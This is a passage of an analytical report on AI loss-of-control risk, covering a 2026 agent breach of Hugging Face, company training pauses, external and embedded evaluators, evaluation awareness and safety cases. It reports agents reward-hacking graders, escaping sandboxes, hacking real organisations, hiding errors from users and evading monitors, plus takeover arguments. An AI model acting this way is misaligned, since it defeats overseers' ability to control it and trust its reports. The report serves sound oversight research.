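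The public may know about only a minority of the incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had told investigators it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims.

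Employees can sometimes raise an alarm when outsiders lack the information to do so. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety, two of whom had helped to investigate the breach. The three said the company was punishing them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. But the three also warned that their former colleagues had become more reluctant to speak, which could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

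### What the companies stopped

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI paused some uses of its frontier models inside its research systems. On 18 August it announced a wider pause, in which it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, concern about Astra's cyber capabilities was another reason. The largest planned run remained on hold, but Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

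On 20 September an agent in a training run got limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. This was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. For three weeks, anyone relying on the company's public statements would have thought that training was still paused.

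Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during testing. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

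Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to help build later ones.

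In all these cases the company decided to stop, chose what to exempt and set the conditions for restarting. California has sued for an injunction, which a company could not lift on its own.

### What a voluntary stop proves

OpenAI and Anthropic have now used their power to halt a system, so it is no longer the mere claim that *Who Can Say No?* warned of. The pauses also show that commercial pressure does not always prevent a halt, even an expensive one. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from meeting its new security standards.

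These pauses don't prove that a company will stop in time or for long enough. OpenAI paused only after its agents had got out, and its September pause lasted 11 days. The earlier payoff table pointed to short pauses of this kind. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint because no incident forced it. But according to UNN, the new 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research has continued. Amodei wrote that only law can ensure wide compliance.

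How quickly a run is stopped also matters. California alleges that OpenAI detected the 20 September escape within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until people intervened. If that is true, OpenAI had fixed its problem with detecting escapes but still had a problem stopping them quickly. Agents can do a lot in a few hours. Within a few hours of the first message on the new message board in July, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages.

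As part of its decision to restart, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments before 1 October. They found routes to the live internet, and the company fixed the flaws they had used. It reported that it had found no route that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". The exercise was sensible and probably better than what most companies do. But "trivially" leaves room for routes that take some effort, and the July agents put in a great deal of effort. The exercise also can't show how many flaws remain undiscovered.

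On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year that found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

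These pauses concerned models that might escape or do damage. None of them addresses gradual disempowerment, because pausing training for a few weeks does not slow the replacement of workers by models already on sale.

### Poor security, or something worse

Poor security is the least alarming explanation of the July breach. On this view, a better-run laboratory would have avoided it, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) found significant gaps in the company's monitoring and governance. OpenAI had also removed protections that its customers' systems keep. It later ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

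Better security might well have prevented the breach, but it only limits what agents can do and doesn't explain why so many of them tried to get around it. OpenAI found part of the explanation in its own training. In one run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and some received rewards for work they had completed by cheating, so the training was strengthening the behaviour that security was supposed to contain. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The September escape, which came after a month of security improvements, supports this view.

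OpenAI called the breach an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. Each of these is common on its own. OpenAI had accidentally included impossible tasks in its training as early as May. Developers build in persistence because customers want agents that finish difficult work, and developers already sell systems in which agents cooperate.

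There is evidence that the agents were not hostile to humans. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents reasoned about altering the records of their own work, the purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, never people. This evidence is less reassuring about control, since an agent can do serious harm in pursuit of a test score.

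Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped invent a standard method of training models from human feedback, is much more pessimistic. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its Safety and Security Committee, but he was speaking for himself. In three lectures in November 2026, which he and Wiblin published with an introduction, he argued that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By "takeover" he means that AI systems would be in charge as humans are today, and people who wanted to stop them would be unable to.

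The introduction summarises his view that the breach followed "almost the same arc" as an attempted takeover would. Agents with a shared aim found one another, divided up the work, gathered access and ended up controlling the computers running their tests. Some risked failing their tasks to get information for the group. Unlike in a takeover attempt, the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

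How much this resemblance proves depends on how likely those two steps are. Christiano argues that training produces models that want high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. An agent that wants a high score has a reason to get round anyone who might lower it, so the first missing step does not seem far-fetched. The second is a much larger step, and the July agents showed no sign of it. Christiano says nobody has a quantitative model or a set of comparable past events for calculating the risk. He puts it at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and calls this kind of figure a subjective opinion. A policymaker might reasonably act on such an expert judgment, but it does not establish an upper or lower limit on the probability.

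*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI dated 21 September, was more cautious. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it said that stopping this activity does not demonstrate that humans will keep control of more capable agents. OpenAI recovered by shutting the agents down, locking away the model and rebuilding the affected systems. However, those agents were trying to pass a test, and their runs ended on schedule. The recovery is evidence about agents of that kind, while a guarantee would have to cover agents that are better at hacking and have some reason to resist.

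Research on earlier models gives weaker grounds for alarm. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of them rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They classed a study as only speculative if it had a serious failing on any of these.

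The evidence for six of the eight properties was rated "weakly plausible", including strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking, the kind of cheating that drove the July attack. The evidence on autonomous replication was speculative, with one study for it and one against. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible".

A sceptic can fairly cite this review against anyone who says that experiments have already established the danger. Its two lead authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, and its modest verdict does little to help that campaign. But "weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk. The studies also covered models available up to mid-2025, older than those in the breach, and the review did not consider the gradual handover of decisions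 to AI.

No study in the review scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world. The breach provides some of the missing real-world evidence for reward hacking, because the agents attacked a real company and no researcher had staged the attack. But a single incident can't show how often this happens. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible research may never produce strong evidence of this kind for the most dangerous properties, because the experiments would themselves be dangerous.

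Investigators can learn more from accidents if companies let them. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would need the ability to run every model involved, complete records, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand full transcripts. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans for repair, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published.

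## Testing by outside evaluators

The investigators of the Hugging Face breach began work after the damage was done. Most outside evaluators work earlier, usually testing a model before its release to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards work. The best known are two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and METR, a non-profit whose staff helped investigate the breach.

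### How evaluators get access and whom they tell

Both government bodies started as AI Safety Institutes and were renamed in 2025. They can test a model before release only if its developer agrees. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes their first joint test, in 2024, of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured its abilities in biology, cyberattack and software. It completed 90 per cent of the cyber tasks at non-expert level and 36 per cent of those at apprentice level. The testers also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to answer questions it should refuse, and the model gave "answers that should have been prevented". The institutes published these results about four weeks after Anthropic released the model.

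Developers usually give testers a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some stage of its training. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outside testers received early checkpoints of its o3 model and the versions it was preparing to launch. It said it reports the findings "where possible and relevant" in the document that accompanies each model, so the company decides what is relevant. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, outside tests of GPT-5 covered long unsupervised tasks, deception, attempts to subvert oversight, laboratory planning and cyberattack.

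METR also depends on agreements, and it has sometimes had little time for testing. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported METR's complaint about testing o3 and o4-mini in 2025. METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, and warned that testing capabilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

By early 2026 METR had obtained better terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company provided its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company. The companies then approved what private information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version.

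None of the three bodies can block a release. All three can warn the developer and publish whatever their agreements allow, and the two institutes can also warn their governments. Some laws provide for audits or official inspections, but this kind of testing continues only as long as the developers consent.

### A measure that ran out of tasks

METR's measurements of AI agents show how a test can reach its limit. To turn its estimates of human working time into a single figure, the time horizon, METR fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures across a set of tasks. The curve can take this form:

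*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task, *t* is the time a human would need, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which the agent's chance of success is one half. Because the horizon is measured in human time, an agent with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

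To estimate *h*, METR needs some tasks that the agent mostly completes and some that it mostly fails. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take a human 16 hours or longer. Suppose that all five take exactly 16 hours, that *k* is 1, and that only these five tasks count. An agent that completes three then has a horizon of 24 hours, and one that completes four has a horizon of 64 hours. No finite horizon fits an agent that completes all five. METR's real calculation uses every task, which makes the estimate more stable, but shorter tasks that all the strongest models complete are little help in finding where those models begin to fail.

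Cheating further complicated the measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 16 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported. There is no obviously correct way to count these attempts. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the work honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do.

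METR concluded that it could not treat any of these figures as a robust measurement. It had said in May that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the problem had grown by its November update. Longer tasks would help, but they are slow to build because a skilled person may have to spend weeks on a single task to establish how long it takes.

The time horizon is still good evidence that models have improved quickly. It is much less useful for showing that a model is safe, because that requires an upper limit on what the model can do. Once a model has completed nearly everything in the suite, METR can give only a lower limit.

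### What a clean result is worth

Even a test with plenty of suitable tasks only samples a model's behaviour, and a finite sample cannot rule out a rare failure. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Testers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities. Inconclusive tests can still be useful. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices trying to make biological weapons.

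Evaluation awareness can distort test results. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 5 per cent of the time when it does not suspect a test. Testers would observe misbehaviour in 1 per cent of cases (0.2 × 5 per cent). If the model never suspected a test in real use, it would misbehave there 5 per cent of the time, five times the observed rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in the 1 per cent figure without correcting it.

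In 2025, Anthropic said its Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown signs of suspecting a test in about 13 per cent of automated scenarios, according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* ("I think you're testing me"). Anthropic took this as a reason to make its scenarios more realistic. The figure covers only suspicion that the model displayed, so the true share may have been higher.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, met the same problem that year in joint work with OpenAI. The two organisations were testing a training method meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly working against their developers. After the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this suspicion made covert actions less common. The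 researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites further joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. That fits the July breach, in which the agents knew they were in a test. A model that recognises a test may try harder to get whatever it thinks the test rewards, which makes its behaviour safer only if the grader rewards the right thing and can see what the model did.

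Evaluators often rely on a model's written reasoning, the intermediate steps it produces before it answers or acts. This has been valuable, for instance in investigating the July breach, but the reasoning may omit some of what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers included hints in questions and looked at cases in which the hint changed the answer. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

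Training may make written reasoning a worse guide as models improve. A model trained to please graders may learn to leave out whatever they would mark down. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Catching this counts in favour of OpenAI's monitoring, but OpenAI can't tell from the cases it caught how many it missed.

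There is also far more of this text than people can read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Some researchers are more hopeful about testing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to predict which models would be dangerous. They used 29 tasks to score 13 models on misaligned motive, ability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores because they reasoned that a model needs all three to escape control. They then put each model through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only if the model achieved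 the harmful aim and a monitoring model missed it.

The combined score from this fairly cheap set of tests had a correlation of 0.84 with models' average failure rates, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite having similar capabilities, which shows that danger does not depend on capability alone. A developer could use such a score to decide which model needs more work.

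However, with only 13 models, a correlation of 0.84 is consistent with a true value between about 0.54 and 0.95, by a standard approximation. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57. The failures were also simulated, so the study shows only that one set of tests predicts another. If a model behaves differently whenever it suspects a test, both sets could be wrong in the same direction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully observe a real loss of control until after it has happened.

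### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators themselves favour working inside the companies as a remedy. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model might act inside the company long before its release. The risk also depends partly on how the company monitors the model and responds to warnings, which an outsider with access only to the finished model cannot examine. Evaluators who have seen the training data can also better judge whether good behaviour in a test is likely to be genuine.

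On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised the same.

Six days later, Anthropic made its first appointment, the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The choice raised a question about Accenture's independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that the two firms already ran a joint business group, and that evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties. Anthropic also pays for Accenture's work. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

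The arrangement with METR is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. But a later Reuters report, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, says Anthropic became more open during the talks.

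OpenAI named four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. The table compares four of the arrangements at the two companies.

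| Evaluator and company | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
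| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, limited to agreed claims, models and periods | Two reports. OpenAI can request redaction of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Controls its report, subject to redactions, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |

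Transluce states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. The limits on conversation may matter most. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. At OpenAI, Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees the company has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages either.

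OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The first point is true, and Anthropic has said the same. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the four assessors credible and their work worthwhile, but insists that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. That seems fair, since OpenAI has let outsiders see more than before but less than it said it would.

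An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three people OpenAI dismissed in October link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes the link.

The most valuable term in these agreements may be the right to describe what the evaluator could not see. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. These disclosures let readers distinguish a test that found no problems from a question the evaluator could not examine. Readers still can't check the missing evidence, as with METR's study of Anthropic's rate of progress.

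### Finding a fault and grounding the fleet

Outside evaluators can find problems that companies miss. In a recent pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a gap in monitoring that the company had not found, even though it employed security specialists and knew its own systems far better than the reviewers did. Without the review, the gap might have remained until an agent exploited it.

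Evaluators can also put pressure on a company by publishing their findings. Customers, employees, investors and legislators may respond to a bad report, so a company that expects one has a reason to fix the problem beforehand. This pressure is probably the best argument that evaluators have some power. But it works slowly, and a company can decide that the commercial cost of delay is worse than the criticism.

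Aviation regulators can stop the use of an unsafe product without having to embarrass its manufacturer into acting, but no outside evaluator of AI has comparable authority. A manufacturer cannot put a new type of airliner into passenger service until a regulator has certified it, and the regulator can later ground every aircraft of that type. In March 2019, authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two had crashed within five months. Boeing's competitors gained nothing by ignoring the order, since it applied to one faulty model and the same authorities could ground theirs too.

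Anthropic prefers a comparison with banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, though Clubic reports that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can give the bank orders, even if, as Credit Suisse showed, it may fail to use its powers. METR's team at Anthropic has comparable access to information, but it reports to a non-profit that can publish but cannot give Anthropic orders.

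Evaluators with a veto could still fail to detect a dangerous system. Regulators certified the 737 MAX and grounded it only after 346 people had died. They could still act because the remaining aircraft could not resist the order. If an AI system has escaped human control, a halt after the first disaster might come too late. An AI regulator would therefore need the power to refuse permission beforehand and tests good enough to show which systems to refuse. It would also need a different remit to deal with gradual disempowerment, because none of the assessments now planned at OpenAI covers that risk.

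Aviation also requires the manufacturer to show that its aircraft meets the safety rules, whereas AI evaluators have usually had to find faults themselves. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or refute. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI will examine four such claims, including that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. Even if Apollo Research finds that claim false, OpenAI will decide whether to stop using the model.

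## Safety cases and mathematical proof

The operator of a nuclear power station must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. An AI developer that had to justify its safety claims before proceeding would be in much the same position. Other safety-critical industries also use safety cases, although the debate about them for frontier AI is still young, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), "safe enough" means only that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore doesn't have to prove that nothing will go wrong, but it is a guarantee in the sense used here if its evidence puts a tight enough bound on the probability of disaster.

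### How a safety case works

Suppose an operator claims that its reactor will melt down less than once in 50,000 years. The safety case breaks this claim into smaller ones that engineers can check. In a much simplified example with invented figures, a meltdown happens only if the site loses outside power and both emergency generators fail. Records show that the site loses power once in ten years, and tests show that each generator fails once in a hundred attempts. If the generators fail independently, the yearly chance of a meltdown is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, which is below the claimed limit of 1 in 50,000.

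A good reviewer would question the word "independently". If one power cut in a thousand comes with a flood that disables both generators, floods alone add a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure each year, and the safety case no longer holds. In 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi flooded emergency generators for several reactors at once, and three reactors melted down.

In their guidance, European and American aviation regulators ask the maker of a large airliner to show that a catastrophic failure will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and that no single fault can cause one. Engineers estimate this rate from the measured failure rates of parts and their knowledge of how the parts work together, rather than by flying a billion hours. They have no such rates for mistakes in software, so certification relies on how strictly the maker specified, wrote and tested the code.

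A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was riddled with errors. It also found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had written the argument to fit that conclusion.

### OpenAI's proposal for frontier training

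On 28 September 2026, with its most capable models still on hold after the second escape, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

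The documentation must cover how the company trains a model to behave, contains it and monitors it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, staff and AI agents would check the training data, and developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating. Automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning might learn to hide its plans. OpenAI would also have partly trained models attack its own sandboxes, and would store agents' records where nobody can alter them. The run would stop automatically if staff did not respond to an urgent alert in time, which would fix the fault California alleges in the September escape.

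The guidelines also change who can block a training run. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training") that a colleague must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. This is an improvement because one leader can stop a run that a majority would have approved, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff.

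He thinks the guidelines would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but he doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. The precautions don't show how much risk remains. In the reactor example, the argument connects each generator's failure rate to the chance of a meltdown. Nobody has a comparable way to use a cleaned dataset and a thoroughly attacked sandbox to estimate the chance that a model escapes. If a team of models attacks a sandbox for a month and fails to get out, that is useful evidence about those models, but a better hacker might succeed.

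The proposal is also narrow, covering reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model by OpenAI or its customers. When OpenAI published the guidelines, it said it was still putting them into practice. It resumed frontier training three days later, on 1 October, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

By 18 November OpenAI had introduced a safety case process and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so during research it depends heavily on sandboxes and restricted access. A safety case could claim either that a model will not try to escape or that it would fail if it tried. OpenAI has little evidence for the first claim, and the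 second becomes harder to support as models improve.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later proposed common standards that would require every developer to show adequate safeguards before its models passed set capability limits. OpenAI favours basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Even a perfect measure of capability would not limit how often people may come to harm, as aviation's numerical targets do.

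### How many clean tests it takes

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run the system many times and count the failures. Under the 3/*n* rule described earlier, a developer needs three million independent, failure-free trials to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no further failures, to show the same thing. Fixing the fault instead would change the model, and strictly speaking the count would start again from zero.

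Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents and each takes 100 consequential actions a day. Neither figure is unreasonably high. Together the agents would take three million such actions a day, so a failure rate of one in a million would mean three failures a day on average.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Failures in the fleet at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 a day |
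| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3 a day |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | About 1 a year |

The true failure rate could be far below the bound, and most failures might do little harm. But even one irreversible failure a year would be intolerable. To keep the yearly chance of one below one in a thousand, the company would need a rate below about one in a trillion per action. Showing this by testing alone would take more than three trillion trials without such a failure, or about 3,000 years of the whole fleet's work.

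These figures assume independent trials, but AI tests are rarely independent. A tester who runs 3,000 scenarios 1,000 times each has three million results but only 3,000 situations. A standard way to approximate the equivalent number of independent trials is to divide the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With *ρ* at 0.5, the three million trials are equivalent to about 6,000 independent ones, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in 2,000.

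Correlated failures are also dangerous after release, because every agent in the fleet may be a copy of the same model with the same flaw. An average of three failures a day could mean three small accidents every day, or none for 27 years and then a day on which all 30,000 agents fail together. A company can clean up after three accidents, but it may not recover from 30,000 at once, particularly if the agents cooperate as they did in the Hugging Face breach.

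Models also change before anyone can finish testing them. If each trial takes ten hours, three million trials take 30 million hours. Even with 3,400 copies running in parallel, which a rich company might well afford, the trials would take about a year. But OpenAI had planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra within two months. thezvi reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the newer model showed more deception than its predecessor. Any safety record the older model had built up would have been a poor guide to the newer one.

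### What Anthropic found in its transcripts

Anthropic's published counts of real failures show how hard it is to derive a failure rate from such counts. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January of that year, in transcripts the first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

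Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Seven runs out of 481 million, counting the fourth incident, is about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower because Anthropic had added a great many transcripts, including some from work unrelated to hacking, not because the models had become safer.

Neither figure measures how often Claude fails in general. In all four incidents, the model was told to break into a target and ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models. It was also told that it had no internet access, which was false because someone had misconfigured the environment, and it was given no limits on where it could look. Ordinary users rarely create such conditions, so the rate in normal use could be much lower. The search could also have missed failures that involved no break-in, such as lying to a user.

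The rate can be much higher than either figure in some situations. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting signs of whether it was real. Claude Mythos 5, the model from the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. In every case the newer models first wrote, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world. Still, a single probability *p* makes little sense when behaviour depends so heavily on the situation. A developer would need to know how often each dangerous situation will arise, including situations that nobody has thought of.

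The four incidents were also correlated. Four of the seven runs were attempts at the same exercise, whose fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and all four attacked that company. More runs of the exercise would probably have produced more break-ins without revealing any new flaw.

The count also depends on what the searchers can recognise. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. When the company tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, it found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had concluded that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted that conclusion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026, with more than 100 contributors) warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so the people in charge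 may struggle to check that oversight.

### The argument that proof is impossible

A proof could cover every situation at once, so nobody would have to count trials. Starting from a result about ordinary programs, some computer scientists argue that it is impossible to prove a sufficiently general AI safe.

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would ever harm a person. If one existed, it could also determine whether any harmless program M eventually finishes or runs for ever. Someone could write a new program that runs M and then, if M finishes, does something harmful. The new program would be dangerous exactly when M finishes, so checking it would reveal whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this for every such program.

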